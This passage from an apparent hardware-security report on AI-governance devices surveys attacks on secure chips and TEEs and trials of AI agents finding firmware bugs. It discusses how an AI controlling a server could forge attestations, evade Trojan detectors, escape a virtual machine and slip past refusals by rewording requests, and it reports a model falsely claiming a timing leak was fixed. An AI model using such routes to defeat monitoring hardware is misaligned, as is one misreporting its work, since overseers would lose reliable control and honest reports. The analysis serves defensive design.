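If N = 11, d = 3, k = 4, r = 5 and h = 2, then h + r × d = 17, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 11. To divide by 4, the chip multiplies by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves remainder 1. Since 6 × 3 = 18 leaves remainder 7, s = 7. An attacker who knows that k is 4 calculates 4 × 7 − 2 = 26, which leaves remainder 4. To divide by 5, the attacker multiplies by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves remainder 1. The result, 4 × 9 = 36, leaves remainder 3, which is the secret key d.

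Infineon's software divided by k in a series of steps whose durations depended on the numbers involved, and Roche could see those durations in the recordings. The software first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too short to protect k. Infineon fixed this by making the random number longer.

The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey measurements, Roche used an oscilloscope that added another €30,000, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, whereas in 2021 NinjaLab needed a Google security key for about ten hours. The computing then takes about 24 hours, which Roche thinks better software could cut to less than an hour. Cutting open a YubiKey's case took a few minutes and left the key working, but Roche did not look into whether the case could be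 resealed without the owner noticing.

Finding the attack took two years, with long pauses. A YubiKey doesn't let anyone choose or see its secret keys, so Roche practised on a cheap smart card that had a similar chip and let him set the key. Recording 1,000 signatures took about seven hours. He gave up in the summer of 2023 but returned early in 2024 and worked out from the signals exactly how Infineon's software did its division. He had the attack working on the smart card by 21 March and on a YubiKey by 5 April. The flaw was then more than 14 years old. Chips containing it had passed about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels, and the laboratories that did the evaluations, unlike Roche, could read the source code.

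*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a later attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat the attack in two weeks. The team couldn't get a commercial probe in time, so Kondziela wound a half-millimetre loop from thin cable and mounted it in a copper tube from a discarded heating part. This homemade probe picked up the signal that Roche had described. The two weeks ended before the team could record the signal cleanly enough to recover a key, and they had not yet done the analysis.

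The team knew from Roche's report where to look, and most of their difficulties were practical. A relay closed at slightly unpredictable times, two amplifiers interfered with each other, and the oscilloscope had a faulty delay setting. A clever adviser might have helped with all of these problems, but someone would still have had to do the physical work, such as soldering.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

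Cloud servers have a different kind of protection, the *trusted execution environment* (TEE). The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's owner can't read it, and it signs attestations about what it is running. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies working on using such attestations to give a credible record of how a developer trained an AI model.

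In the past two years, researchers have repeatedly defeated TEEs by tampering with the memory modules next to the processor. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) broke AMD's attestation by making two memory addresses lead to the same location. They needed about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a module. Intel and AMD added checks for this. The same team then built Battering RAM, a small circuit that sits between the processor and the memory. According to KU Leuven, the team's university, it costs less than €50 and extracts sensitive data from protected servers. SecurityWeek reported that it works against both SGX and SEV-SNP and can stay inactive to avoid detection.

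Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, a passive attack that observes data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put its cost at less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics. The attack extracted the key that a server uses to sign attestations, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that it did so within 45 minutes.

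These attacks were all on DDR4, an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the listening attack to DDR5, which the newest servers use. Earlier research had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser not designed for the job. The analyser could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel's protection requires at least eight memory modules. So they worked out how the processor spreads data across the modules and changed the operating system to send the data they wanted to the module they were monitoring.

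The attackers get the signing key without breaking the encryption, because the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. To sign an attestation, the processor uses a secret number k as Roche's chip did, looking up a few bits of it at a time in a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups. The attackers record each entry's encrypted form as the processor fills the table, then match every later lookup to an entry. The 64 matches give them all of k, which they use to calculate the signing key.

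With that key, Chuang and colleagues could forge attestations from a fully updated Intel machine. They also ran work on unprotected Nvidia graphics processors while passing Nvidia's attestation check, which accepted an attestation from a different computer. These attestations could have completely misled a regulator who relied on them to learn what AI chips were doing. Intel indicated that no update to its current processors can change the encryption. Its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope.

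Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute physical attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A server's owner has both physical access and kernel control, while a cleaner with three minutes in a data centre has only physical access. An AI that had taken over the server's software would have kernel control but would still need someone like the cleaner to carry out the physical part of the attack.

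### Attacks through commands and public keys

Some of the best-known breaks of protected hardware did not involve opening it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge used the IBM 4758's own commands to extract keys from it. The 4758 was a hardware security module used by banks, and its casing had the highest security rating of its day. Each command was harmless on its own, but a certain combination let a key out in a form weak enough to crack. An attacker needed a period of access to the computer that the module served and permission to use one of its key-loading commands, so the attack suited a dishonest bank employee better than a stranger. The casing could not prevent the attack because there was no physical tampering to detect.

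In 2019, researchers at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, found programming errors in how another company's hardware security module handled commands. Anyone who could reach the module over a network, even without a password, could take it over and read its keys. The researchers could also install altered firmware that kept working after later updates. They found the errors by studying a module of their own, but an attacker could then exploit them without touching the target.

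The 2017 ROCA attack needed even less. An attacker needed only a public key, which is available to everyone, and a lot of computing. The software on many Infineon chips chose the prime numbers for RSA keys in a way that gave them a recognisable structure. This made some public keys much easier to factor, and factoring a public key reveals the private one. Roche counts ROCA among the most important discoveries that independent researchers have made about highly certified chips. Finding the structure and working out how to exploit it were both mathematical work, and AI has recently used this kind of work to find weaknesses in cryptography that people had missed.

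### When software disturbs the hardware

An AI running on the guarded machine may also be able to cause faults from the inside. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge in closely packed rows. In the Row Hammer attacks that Omohundro worries about, a program reads the same rows over and over, which can flip bits in a neighbouring row that the program isn't allowed to change. If a flipped bit records who may access what, the program can give itself new permissions.

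Plundervolt, from 2019, used a feature of some Intel processors that lets privileged software lower the voltage to save energy. Researchers lowered it just enough that calculations inside SGX came out wrong, and could work out secret keys from the wrong answers. An attacker at a bench can cause the same kind of fault with a voltage glitch, but Plundervolt did it without bench equipment. Intel responded with updates that let owners switch off the voltage control.

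*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a more serious break of AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, known as Milan. Each contains a small, separate security processor that is the root of trust and signs attestations. Its signing keys come from a 256-bit secret seed stored in microscopic fuses.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from any one bug in the security processor's firmware. In simplified terms, the chip runs the seed through a hash function 255 − v times and gives only the result to firmware version v. Version 10 therefore receives a value hashed 245 times, and version 3 receives one hashed 252 times. Someone who takes over version 3 can hash its value further to get the values for versions 2 and 1, but can't get the value for version 10, because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

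Shen and Qin exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned without technical details in a 2021 bulletin. AMD had signed the encrypted firmware instead of the decrypted firmware, so an attacker who could change the decryption key could turn a correctly signed file into different instructions. Shen and Qin could choose one instruction by searching through about 2<sup>32</sup> keys, which took a few minutes on average. Choosing two would have taken an infeasible 2<sup>64</sup> tries, but one was enough to make the security processor run their own program.

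This gave them control only of outdated firmware, which the hashing should have made harmless. But they noticed that the chip prevented its firmware from reading the fuses after startup, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Shen and Qin could set one fuse to 1, restart the server and see whether the signing key had changed. If it had, the fuse had been 0. Otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for every fuse takes 256 restarts, or about 21 hours at five minutes each. AMD had designed an error check for these fuses that could have stopped the attack, but had left it off.

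By the end, every fuse is at 1 and the chip has lost its original seed. But the attacker has a copy and can use it to forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. (Shen and Qin also found a method that makes the chip trust the attacker's firmware and leaves the seed intact.) Researchers had previously needed a complex physical attack to get the same seed.

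The attack requires complete control of the server's main software and of the storage that holds its firmware. An AI in a restricted program on such a server would first have to escape into the main software. AMD's later processors also check the decrypted firmware, which removes the flaw that Shen and Qin started from. But their attack shows that a separate security processor may be vulnerable even if it runs none of the customers' programs. AMD's was vulnerable because it loaded its firmware from a place that the main computer could change.

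Software attacks on Intel's TDX have also appeared this year. *TDXRay* describes several that run entirely on the host machine and need no physical access. Before publishing, the researchers notified companies that rely on confidential computing to keep AI users' data private, including Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The costs side by side

| Attack | Attacker's position | Equipment and cost | People and skill | Time | Devices destroyed | What the attacker gained |
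|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLE 66 (2010) | Holding the chip | Ion-beam workstation and microscopes; about $200,000 for the whole job | One expert in taking chips apart | 6 to 9 months, then 6 to 7 hours a chip | Many cheap samples | The chip's code and keys |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Holding the device | Probe and oscilloscope; €10,000, or €40,000 as used | One side-channel expert, with some help | 2 years with pauses, then minutes with the device and 24 hours of computing | None required, but the case has to come open | The signing key, and so a clone |
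| BadRAM (2024) | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | University team | One visit | None required | Broken AMD attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Access to the motherboard | Under €50 | University team | Circuit stays in place | None required | Data from protected programs |
| WireTap (2025) | Access to the server | Under $1,000, second-hand | University team | 45 minutes | None required | Intel attestation key |
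| TEE.fail (2025) | Access to the server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000, second-hand | Six researchers; soldering and reverse engineering | 3 minutes once prepared | None required | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from AMD servers |
| AMD Milan (2026) | Control of the server's software and firmware | An ordinary server | Two researchers; reverse engineering | Minutes of searching, then up to 256 restarts | One method overwrites the chip's seed | Forged attestations for any firmware version |

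The costs fall steeply from top to bottom, mostly because the targets differ. Infineon built the SLE 66 to keep its secrets from someone holding it. Intel and AMD built their TEEs mainly to stop malicious software in data centres, where guards and locked doors would keep people away from the memory modules. The $50 attacks are therefore poor evidence of what it would cost to open a good secure element, but they are more relevant to plans that would rely on ordinary server chips held by the party under inspection.

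### Whether the attacks work outside laboratories

Some engineers think that most published hardware attacks matter more to researchers' careers than to anyone's security. Rowhammer fits their view. The attacker has to know the target's exact memory and software, and has to run a program on it for minutes or days without interruption. The machine must not correct its memory errors too quickly, and it must not crash when bits start flipping at random. A satellite's computer can deny an attacker all of these conditions. It runs fixed code from read-only memory, accepts only a few kinds of message, and may have two duplicates that outvote it if it makes a mistake. Ordinary criminals have easier methods, such as leaving infected USB sticks where people will find them.

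This is encouraging for the designer of a proof checker, because the checker is a small program with one job and can run on a machine much more like the satellite's than a cloud server. The objection is less convincing as a prediction about AI attackers. An AI that works on a server for months may know its hardware precisely and have all the time it needs. Criminals prefer USB sticks because they are easier than breaking chips, but an attacker would have no easier option if a chip were the only thing between it and its goal.

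Companies that run blockchain services on TEEs had similarly argued that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues bought second-hand parts to test this claim. They also attacked software that people were using, including BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month on the Ethereum blockchain. For Secret, a network for private contracts, they showed how to get the single master key that protected everyone's data. Several services have since started to check that a server is in a known data centre before trusting it, so they now rely partly on the building's physical security.

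Needing a laboratory is a more serious obstacle when the chip is a good secure element. According to *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance*, a 2011 talk from the University of Cambridge, attacks that penetrate a chip give almost unlimited access to its contents but require expensive tools, knowledgeable people and time. They also leave traces or destroy the device. Traces matter to an attacker who wants to return a YubiKey before its owner misses it. If the attacker owns the device, traces matter only if someone inspects it, and damage matters only if the attacker still needs it to work.

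### What an unbroken device proves

A successful attack proves that the device could be broken with roughly the resources the attackers used. The absence of a known attack is harder to interpret, and it matters most for the devices that designers would choose. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale in April 2025 with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The devices, from IBM and Private Machines, are all tamper-responsive, and nobody had publicly broken any of them.

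How reassuring the lack of published breaks is depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a good research team could break such a device. If a break would have had a 90 per cent chance of being published by now were the device breakable, then hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If the chance of publication was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because both companies reveal little about how their protections work, and a researcher would need to obtain several expensive modules and be willing to ruin them.

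EUCLEAK revealed a flaw in the signature software on Infineon's chips that had existed for 14 years without anyone publicly breaking it. The chips were cheap and extremely common, and professional evaluators had examined them about 80 times. Anyone who took the lack of public breaks as strong evidence of security would have been wrong, even though these chips had received far more attention than IBM's modules are likely to get.

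The published record also leaves out many successes. An intelligence agency that can open a popular secure element has good reason to keep that secret, since its targets would otherwise switch to something else. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they give no example, so this is an informed guess. They also say the cost per device is hard to estimate. Public researchers leave some products untested. Roche notes that small companies like NinjaLab find it difficult to attack products that are critical to governments, such as passports, even as a demonstration. Several passport programs use the vulnerable Infineon software, and he had not checked whether the attack works on their passports.

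The published record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers choose targets they expect to break and seldom publish failures. Roche turned to the Infineon division software after failing to break another part of the same calculation. If he had not reopened the project in 2024, there would probably be no report, and nobody would have counted two years of work as evidence that the chip was secure. Kondziela's account is unusual because it describes an attempt that failed to recover the key. A list of published attacks therefore makes chips in general look weaker than they are, but a particular chip with no published attack may still be less secure than it seems.

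Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that somebody broke an older IBM coprocessor. The famous case is the IBM 4758, which was broken through the commands it accepts, not through its top-rated casing. Even if today's modules have an equally good casing, an attacker that can't physically handle the device would try the commands first, and tamper response offers little protection against that. The clean record of the top-rated devices is fair evidence that a small team with a modest budget can't open them easily. It is very little evidence about a well-funded state, and even less about an attacker with better ideas than either.

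### Mental work and physical work

Attackers spent most of their time finding a method and much less using it. Tarnovsky needed at least six months to open his first chip and a working day for each one after that. Roche took two years to find an attack that then required a few minutes with the device and a day of computing. If the search had consisted entirely of thinking, a specialist-level AI could have greatly shortened it.

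But some of the searching was physical. Tarnovsky could not have deduced the layout of the mesh, so he had to strip chips and photograph them. Roche based his theories about Infineon's software on recordings, and he had to make new recordings to test them. A more intelligent attacker would have needed fewer experiments, because a better analyst learns more from each recording, but would probably still have needed some. Experiments can be avoided when the information already exists in digital form. Infineon and its evaluators had the source code, and an AI that stole it might have found the slow division without any recordings. It would then have needed a probe only for the attack itself.

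Shen and Qin's work was almost entirely mental. They read old security bulletins, reconstructed firmware and noticed that two protections didn't fit together. Their equipment was a server that obeyed commands. Finding ROCA and the faulty commands in the IBM and Ledger cases also took almost entirely mental work, apart from the modules that researchers used for study. An AI with the same skill and access to software would need little else.

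Insight can reduce the cost of equipment, so an estimate that starts from past human attacks and subtracts only the cost of skill would underestimate an AI attacker. Chuang and colleagues replaced a $170,000 set-up with one costing less than $1,000 because they understood the problem better, and Shen and Qin replaced a physical attack with a program. An AI with more insight than these researchers would presumably find more such substitutions, although nobody can tell from past cases how many remain.

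Physical access has been harder to replace. Nobody has shown how to record a YubiKey's electromagnetic field from another building or insert a circuit under a memory module remotely. A checker with its own power supply, code in read-only memory and a very short list of commands would also block most of the attacks that have worked from a distance. An AI would then probably need somebody with the device in their possession to extract its secrets. That person would need it for a few minutes if the method already existed, or for months if they first had to help find one.

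## Tests of AI on secure-chip firmware and designs

Shen and Qin broke AMD's Milan processors mainly by reading firmware closely. AI systems can also read firmware this way, and researchers have tested them on the firmware and circuit designs of real secure chips.

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to proof-checking hardware. The team, most of whom worked at Google at the time, had AI agents search three root-of-trust projects whose code is public. Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into data-centre processors. OpenTitan is a separate security chip, used in Chromebooks. OpenPRoT is firmware for chips that check a server's other components before letting them start.

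### Bugs that don't crash anything

Many flaws in a root of trust never cause a crash, so automated bug-hunting can miss them, because it usually works by feeding a program strange inputs and watching for crashes. For example, Caliptra's firmware accepts more than a hundred commands from the rest of the processor and reserves some of them for privileged callers. Until this year, several of these commands didn't check who was calling, so an unprivileged program could reach memory that should have been off limits. Each command ran as written, and only someone who knew which callers Caliptra trusts would have recognised the mistake.

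Some protective code looks like a mistake. OpenTitan's firmware checks certain values twice in a row. It also stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. In binary these are 011100111001 and 000111010100, which differ in eight places. An attacker who disturbs the chip therefore has to flip eight particular bits to turn a "no" into a "yes". An AI that doesn't know the reason for this code may report it as pointless, and may also overlook places where such protection is missing.

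### How the search works

MacDonald and colleagues' system, also called MJOLNIR, is a series of AI agents that all run on the same model. Each agent gets a description of the project's threat model, at most 90 lines long. The search has five steps:

1. A *project expert* surveys the code and documentation. It summarises how the device starts, which parts trust which, and which odd-looking code is deliberate. Later agents can put questions to it.
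2. *File auditors*, one for each source file, look for flaws in parallel. They can search the rest of the code for anything that their own file uses.
3. A *deduplicator* merges reports that have the same underlying cause.
4. A *sceptical reviewer* tries to reject each remaining report. It has to assume that any code it can't find is safe, and it may call a flaw exploitable only if it can give a step-by-step argument from the source code.
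5. Another agent writes a test that triggers the flaw and runs it in the project's own simulator or test system. The reviewer then examines the test and its output.

The test has to work on the project's unmodified code. Otherwise an AI could appear to prove a flaw by deleting the check it was supposed to bypass. A simple program checks the agent's changes and marks the flaw as unverified if they go beyond test code. The reviewer also rejects tests that replace the code in question with a stand-in, or that would pass whether or not the flaw existed. If no test works, the flaw stays on the list as unverified unless the attempt showed why nobody could exploit it.

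The background knowledge made the system's bug reports more accurate. When the full system ran on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, maintainers judged all 24 of its reports on Caliptra's main firmware to be real bugs. The share fell to 76 per cent without the threat model and to 80 per cent without the project expert. An attacker could supply the same knowledge, since the documentation is public and a 90-line summary takes little work to write.

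### What the agents found

Maintainers have confirmed 64 of the system's findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. Some are duplicates, because 37 came from nine scans of the same Caliptra firmware. The 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, amount to about 16 separate issues. There are probably 40 to 55 distinct bugs in total, which is still a lot for code whose purpose is security. A scan of the Caliptra firmware took about two hours and cost $180 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It cost $31 with Gemini 4 Argon, which is more expensive per word but processed far less text.

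Few of the reports were false alarms. The maintainers, who didn't know which system had produced which report, accepted 83.3 per cent of a sample from Argon and all three from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. For a single agent using Flash without the other steps, the figure was between 66.7 and 78.6 per cent. But these figures depend heavily on what counts as a bug. Two maintainers judged the same 56 reports from the various systems, and one rejected 15 while the other rejected 32. The stricter one gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw by itself. MacDonald and colleagues also count bugs that only let someone stop the device from working, and missing safeguards that matter only if the attacker can also do something else, such as glitch the chip's voltage. They settled the 26 disputed cases themselves and accepted 20 of the reports.

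So there are not necessarily 64 ways of breaking in, or even 40. The severity of the new bugs is not public, because the projects are still fixing them and the details would help attackers. A second test better shows what the system can and can't find. MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed since April 2026, after the training data of both Gemini models ends, and scanned the version from before the fixes. Five of the bugs had published security advisories, which rated one as high severity, three as medium and one as low. The high-severity bug let an attacker bypass firmware update authentication.

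| Kind of known bug | Total | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advisory | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing safeguards, such as failing to erase a secret after use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The better model missed half of the bugs, though it found all five that had advisories. Most of the ordinary bugs that both models missed broke a rule in an outside standard or depended on state the hardware keeps across a restart, and neither is easy to see from a single file.

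An attacker could probably find more bugs with the same models. Flash's auditors found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of those 18, including a secure-boot bypass that later got an advisory. The reviewer is strict because maintainers have little time for false alarms, but an attacker with plenty of AI labour could also follow up the doubtful reports.

Repeating the search also helps. In five scans of the same firmware with Flash, the system reported 25 different issues, and 16 of them appeared in only one scan. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest: if they have seen many species only once, there are probably many more that they haven't seen at all. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number still unseen from how many turned up once (here 16) and twice (here 5):

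(4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 20.

By this estimate, further scans with the same model would eventually find at least 20 more issues. The estimate is rough because MacDonald and colleagues matched issues by their position in the code, and because maintainers checked the reports from only three of the five scans.

The agents ran all of these tests in software, not on manufactured chips, and their simulators can't confirm a flaw that depends on disturbing the hardware. An attacker would still have to reach the vulnerable code on a real machine, and might need to combine several bugs to get anything valuable.

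### Flaws that no update can remove

MacDonald and colleagues also scanned a part of OpenTitan's circuit design that connects the chip's main blocks. It consists of 23,500 lines of *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes a chip's logic before manufacture. In a scan that cost $146, the system reported five flaws and demonstrated each in a circuit simulation, and maintainers confirmed all five. The simulations covered individual modules, so they don't show what the flaws would allow on a complete chip.

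A flaw in RTL is much harder to fix than one in ordinary firmware. Chip makers turn the RTL into a pattern of transistors and wires and print it on every chip. The boot ROM, which holds the first instructions a chip runs, is part of the same pattern, so correcting either means making new chips. Ordinary firmware sits in rewritable memory, so the maker can send out a corrected version, and the ROM checks its signature before running it. An update can't fix a flaw in the ROM itself, because the ROM runs first. Later firmware can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit but can't remove it. Boot ROM flaws of this kind became public in 2018 for the Nintendo Switch and in 2019 for many Apple devices.

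This makes it harder to decide where to put a proof checker. Putting it in ROM would stop an attacker from replacing it the way Shen and Qin replaced AMD's firmware, but a mistake in ROM stays in every device for the device's lifetime. At least ten of the 34 known Caliptra bugs were in boot-ROM code. Any chips already made with that code still have those bugs, and the published corrections show an attacker where to look.

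### Other tests on chip designs

*TrojanGYM* (2026) describes an AI system that writes *hardware Trojans*, small malicious additions to a circuit that an attacker could make with access to its design. The AI writes a Trojan, a test checks that the circuit works, and an automatic detector scores how suspicious the design looks. The AI rewrites the Trojan until the detector passes it. Up to 83.33 per cent of these Trojans escaped detection on three small designs: a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port.

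The detectors in that test converted each design into a graph of connected parts. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026), a review of the field, describes a newer kind that reads the code as text and scores 99 per cent on its own collection of Trojans. That score does not measure whether the detector would catch an AI that had practised against it. An AI that helps to design a chip could practise against any detector it can get a copy of.

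AI also reduces the skill that an attack requires. Knechtel and colleagues describe a study of an international contest in which people with very little hardware experience used AI agents to find vulnerabilities and insert severe Trojans, including some that leaked secrets through side channels. This sort of practice doesn't require privileged access. A similar contest in 2025 told students to use only open-source designs and tools, according to RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025).

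The model makers' safeguards were a minor obstacle. In one set of tests that Knechtel and colleagues review, models refused legitimate security work if the request contained a word like "Trojan", but complied with requests for attacks that the testers presented as routine optimisation. In MacDonald and colleagues' 34 scans, models refused a task only 11 times, although in early experiments they often refused to invent new vulnerabilities.

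A more direct test was due in July 2026 at the Design Automation Conference, a large annual meeting of chip designers. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) invited teams to build AI agents that need as little human help as possible to find flaws in chip designs, insert Trojans and defeat the scrambling that some companies use to hide how a circuit works. The organisers have posted the rules but no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

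Contest results would be weaker evidence than MacDonald and colleagues' results, because contest flaws are often planted. Other researchers have found that AI models can spot planted flaws by comparing versions of a design, without reasoning about security. Models have also memorised many of the standard test problems. One analysis in Knechtel and colleagues' review found signs that most commercial models had seen almost all of a popular set of circuit-design tasks during training.

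Outside chip design, CyberInsider reported that an AI agent tested by the security company Trail of Bits repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine, the software barrier that separates customers on a cloud server. The agent eventually did this by combining previously unknown flaws. An AI confined to one program on a server would need a similar escape before it could try Shen and Qin's attack on AMD.

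### Who gains from cheap searches

Defenders can scan a design for flaws before the chip is made and attackers can get hold of it, when a fix means editing a few lines. A scan costs a few hundred dollars, far less than replacing a faulty chip. Three root-of-trust projects already run MJOLNIR on proposed changes to their code. It scanned more than 800 changes in four months, and maintainers could see its findings while reviewing each one.

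However, defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) tested current models on real circuit designs and found them considerably better at diagnosing security flaws than at repairing them. This weakness doesn't hinder attackers, who don't need to repair anything. Designers who let AI write their code may also be adding flaws. In the 924 hardware and firmware tasks of *HardSecBench* (2026), models often wrote code that worked but left security risks.

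Defenders can keep finding and repairing bugs in ordinary firmware for as long as people use the device, but searching ROM and circuitry is useful to them only until the design goes to the factory. Attackers can search the ROM and circuitry again whenever a better model appears. Of the known Caliptra bugs, Argon found all those that Flash found and seven more, so a company that had checked its design only with Flash would have left those seven for anyone with Argon to find. Secure chips often stay in service for many years, and models improve in much less time. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing hacking skills.

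The defender also has to find every usable flaw, while the attacker may need only one. Suppose a design has four usable flaws and a search has an even chance of finding each of them, which is about Argon's success rate on the known bugs. One search would find all four only 1 time in 16. Five independent searches would have a 1 in 32 chance of missing any given flaw, and an 88 per cent chance of finding all four. But searches with the same model aren't really independent, because some flaws are hard for that model every time. Running it again is unlikely to reveal a flaw that only a later model can find.

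However, a design contains a finite number of flaws, and a small design may contain none. Once all the flaws are fixed, even a better model can't find more. This is the main reason to hope that a small proof checker could withstand an attacker who never stops searching.

### What surrounds a small checker

The trading firm Jane Street built a chip design that shows this rather well, although it was meant as a puzzle. In August 2026 the firm published the physical layout of a small chip and challenged readers to work out what it did. According to Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle*, about 400 people or teams sent in answers, some of them high-school students, and many used tools that AI had written. They turned the shapes in the layout back into logic gates and simulated the result. (Jane Street had left in the names of the standard components to make this easier, and an attacker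 with a real chip would first have to photograph its layers, as Tarnovsky did.)

The chip turned out to be a checker that accepts an 11 by 11 grid only if every row, column and marked region contains exactly two stars and no two stars touch. People who knew the entire design could tell which grids were right, but it gave them no way to make the chip accept a wrong one.

One simulation did accept wrong grids. A solver, Alejandro Soto Franco, described a model of the chip that reproduced the sample signals perfectly but set certain wires to 0 when they should always carry a 1, which switched off the test for touching stars. He caught the error by comparing the model with a second simulator. If a Trojan or a manufacturing fault had held the same wires at 0 in the real chip, it would have accepted wrong grids even though every rule in the design was correct.

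A useful device also needs much more than the checker. A Metamath checker takes a few hundred lines of code, while Caliptra's core firmware takes 37,000 and runs on circuitry described in many thousands more. A single-purpose device could leave much of this out. For instance, five of the 34 known Caliptra bugs were commands that failed to check the caller's privileges, and a device with one command and one kind of caller can't have that problem.

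Other kinds of bug are harder to design away. Another five of the 34 concern the procedure for unlocking a finished chip for debugging, which manufacturers want so they can find out why a chip failed. One of these let someone unlock the chip if the fuses meant to identify the authorised key were blank. Three of the 34, including one of the debugging bugs, involve checking data in memory that something else can still change. In a proof-checking device, an attacker could submit a harmless action with a valid proof, wait for the checker to approve it, and swap in a different action before the machine acts. Copying the action into private memory before checking it prevents this, but a proof that the checker's logic is correct doesn't establish that the device makes the copy.

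Small size does not by itself keep firmware free of bugs. Maintainers confirmed three new bugs in a part of OpenTitan's startup firmware that has only 1,300 lines. After the review, no bug reports remained for a 14,300-line part of Caliptra, although the reviewer could have dismissed real bugs there too.

Formal verification could cover more than the checker. In 2021 researchers published a verified version of DICE, a method that roots of trust use to give each piece of software its own keys. Now that AI can write long proofs, verifying all of a device's firmware may become realistic, and it would rule out many of the mistakes on the Caliptra list. But a proof catches a bug only if the specification includes the rule that the bug breaks. For one of the bugs that both Gemini models missed, that rule was a US standard's requirement to check that the two halves of an encryption key are different.

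Even fully verified firmware depends on the processor to carry out each instruction correctly, and OpenTitan's designers don't assume that it always will. If a verified checker stored its verdict as a single 0 or 1, an attacker who flipped that bit at the right moment would get a forbidden action approved.

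## Tests of AI in side-channel and fault attacks

An attacker has to do laboratory work to flip a stored verdict at the right moment or read a key from a chip's power use. In published trials, AI systems have done much of this work, though with devices or recordings that people had prepared.

### Six stages of laboratory work

A laboratory attack on a chip has roughly six stages:

1. preparing the sample, for example by opening its case
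2. placing probes or connecting wires
3. choosing settings, such as when to disturb the chip and how strongly
4. collecting data
5. analysing the data
6. deciding what to try next.

Preparing samples and placing probes is manual work. Once the equipment is set up and working, a computer can do the rest, because the instruments accept commands and return numbers. The manual work can easily take up most of the time. NCC Group's two-week attempt to repeat EUCLEAK ended before the team had recorded a clean signal. The manual work also affects every later step, and Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, notes that the position of the probe is often crucial. A motorised table can move a probe across a chip under computer control, but no AI did this in the trials below.

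### Recovering keys from power use

In a standard method called *correlation power analysis*, the attacker records a chip's power use while it encrypts many known messages. For each of the 256 possible values of one key byte, the attacker predicts which encryptions should use slightly more power, then calculates the correlation r between the predictions and the recordings. An r of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. With enough recordings, the correct value should give the highest r.

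In *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, Waligóra (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, carry out a power-analysis attack on a common microcontroller attached to an open-source testing kit. The chip ran AES, the most widely used encryption standard, with no protection against such attacks. The models wrote a program that used a standard encryption library, loaded it onto the chip, and recorded and analysed the chip's power use. One run took about 12 seconds of machine time and 200 recordings, and the correct value for the first key byte had a correlation of 0.52. Waligóra supplied the equipment, the software for communicating with the chip and a fast analysis routine. The routine's output to the model also included the true key's rank, which no real attacker would know.

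GPT-4 couldn't finish the attack on decryption for two of the three libraries, and GPT-4o needed a hint. In another test, the model found one letter of a password because the check took 268 clock cycles for the right letter and 224 for the others. Waligóra asked it to fix the leak. It rewrote the check, measured 1,708 cycles for each wrong letter and 1,704 for the right one, and reported that the leak was fixed, even though the difference still identified the right letter. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what current ones would miss.

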